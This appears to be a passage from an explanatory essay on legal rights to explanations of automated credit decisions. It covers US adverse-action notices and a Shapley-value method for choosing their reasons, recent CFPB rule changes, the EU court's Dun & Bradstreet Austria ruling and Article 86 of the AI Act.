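In the United States, a creditor that refuses an application has to send a notice with the "principal reasons". The duty comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. Under the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. By the same standard,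 the cat sentence could name fur, whiskers and claws only if the classifier had relied on them, and it would have to mention a sofa if that was a principal reason.

Shanklin and colleagues identify two purposes behind the duty. It is meant to make lenders less likely to discriminate, which only works if they can't hide the real reason behind a harmless one. It is also meant to help applicants correct errors in their records or improve their chances next time.

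They then examine a procedure for writing these notices that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and for which the bank later filed a patent application:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand. Several measures of credit history might become one factor.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as a reference.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's log-odds of default and the reference's among the factors.
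4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

### What the rules settle

The reason a notice names depends on the choice of reference. Suppose each late payment adds 1.5 to the log-odds of default, and each percentage point of available credit in use adds 0.04. An applicant has one late payment and uses 70 per cent of the available credit. Applicants who were only just approved also have one late payment on average, but use 50 per cent. With them as the reference, late payments contribute nothing and credit use contributes 0.8, so a notice with one reason would name credit use. If the reference is instead a very strong applicant with no late payments who uses 40 per cent, late payments contribute 1.5 and credit use 1.2, so the notice would name late payments. Both notices correctly describe the model, but they compare the applicant with different references.

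Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the line between approval and refusal, because applicants need to know where they fell short. The official interpretation gives two example methods. One compares the applicant with applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average of all applicants. The rules therefore support the closer reference but don't require it or any other single method. The bank's procedure allows a reference close to the line, but the researchers illustrated it with a stronger profile, with a favourable value for every input.

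The rules are less helpful when factors act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds, but only when an applicant has both. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the applicant's other factors.

| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Fall in log-odds if this factor alone is corrected |
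|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent inquiries, even though correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the credit-use figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the right-hand column can also fail. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, they are redundant, like the whiskers and the sofa in the invented cat classifier, and neither would appear on the notice. Shanklin and colleagues don't choose a replacement for the bank's ranking, but they conclude that anyone who uses that ranking must explain why sharing out joint effects is the right way to decide which reasons an applicant sees.

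### Changes to the American rules

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, clarified that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. The CFPB withdrew that guidance and a related 2023 circular in 2025, as part of a broader withdrawal of its guidance. The duty remained because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

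The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule amending the regulation, was published in April and took effect on 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, lists three main changes. The rule removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes. Lenders must still send notices.

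The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule badly weakens the enforcement of fair lending. If so, accurate notices now matter more, because a false one could hide direct discrimination that fewer officials are looking for.

### A phone contract for ten euros

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had assessed her creditworthiness automatically. The refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good, according to the law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

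On 27 February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled that she had a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The judgment, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so a general account of how credit scoring works would not be enough. The court suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, a claim that an intervention can test.

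Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

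Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first in cases like the Austrian one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that this may limit Article 86's practical impact. The article could still matter when an employee makes the final decision with the help of a score.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, which now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so it still applies from 2 August 2026.

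Many people may not be able to use Article 86 yet. The amended Act covers operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed date only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts the operators of nearly every credit-scoring system in use today from both Article 86 and the postponed requirements, though a court might read the exemption more narrowly. The postponed sections also contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

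### Receiving a reason and checking it

An applicant whose notice mentions late payments can check whether they appear in their credit record, which is useful because the record may be wrong. To check whether the model relied on them, someone has to run it again with a different number of late payments. Neither the American notice nor the explanation under Article 86 includes a way to do that. Applicants could correct their records and apply again, but by then other details or the model may have changed.

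The Austrian ruling goes somewhat further. A statement about how different data would have changed the result is a definite prediction, although it comes from the company whose decision is in dispute. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if the company believes the necessary information contains a trade secret, it must submit that information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The headnote of the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), lists verifying the accuracy of the information among the case's subjects. So officials or judges may be able to check an explanation when the customer can't.

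BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. The Act gives public bodies stronger powers than it gives individuals. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order access to the systems it supervises, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists systems used by financial institutions under sectoral rules among those outside its exclusive authority. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation. This may show what a model was designed to use, but they would still need to test what it relied on in a particular case.

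The test would be much easier on a credit application than on a photograph, because an application is a list of values and a tester can change one, such as the number of late payments, without changing the others. In the example with four factors, four extra runs of the model would show that the notice left out the two factors that would help the applicant most if corrected. The lender can do those runs at any time, but the applicant has to rely on the notice.
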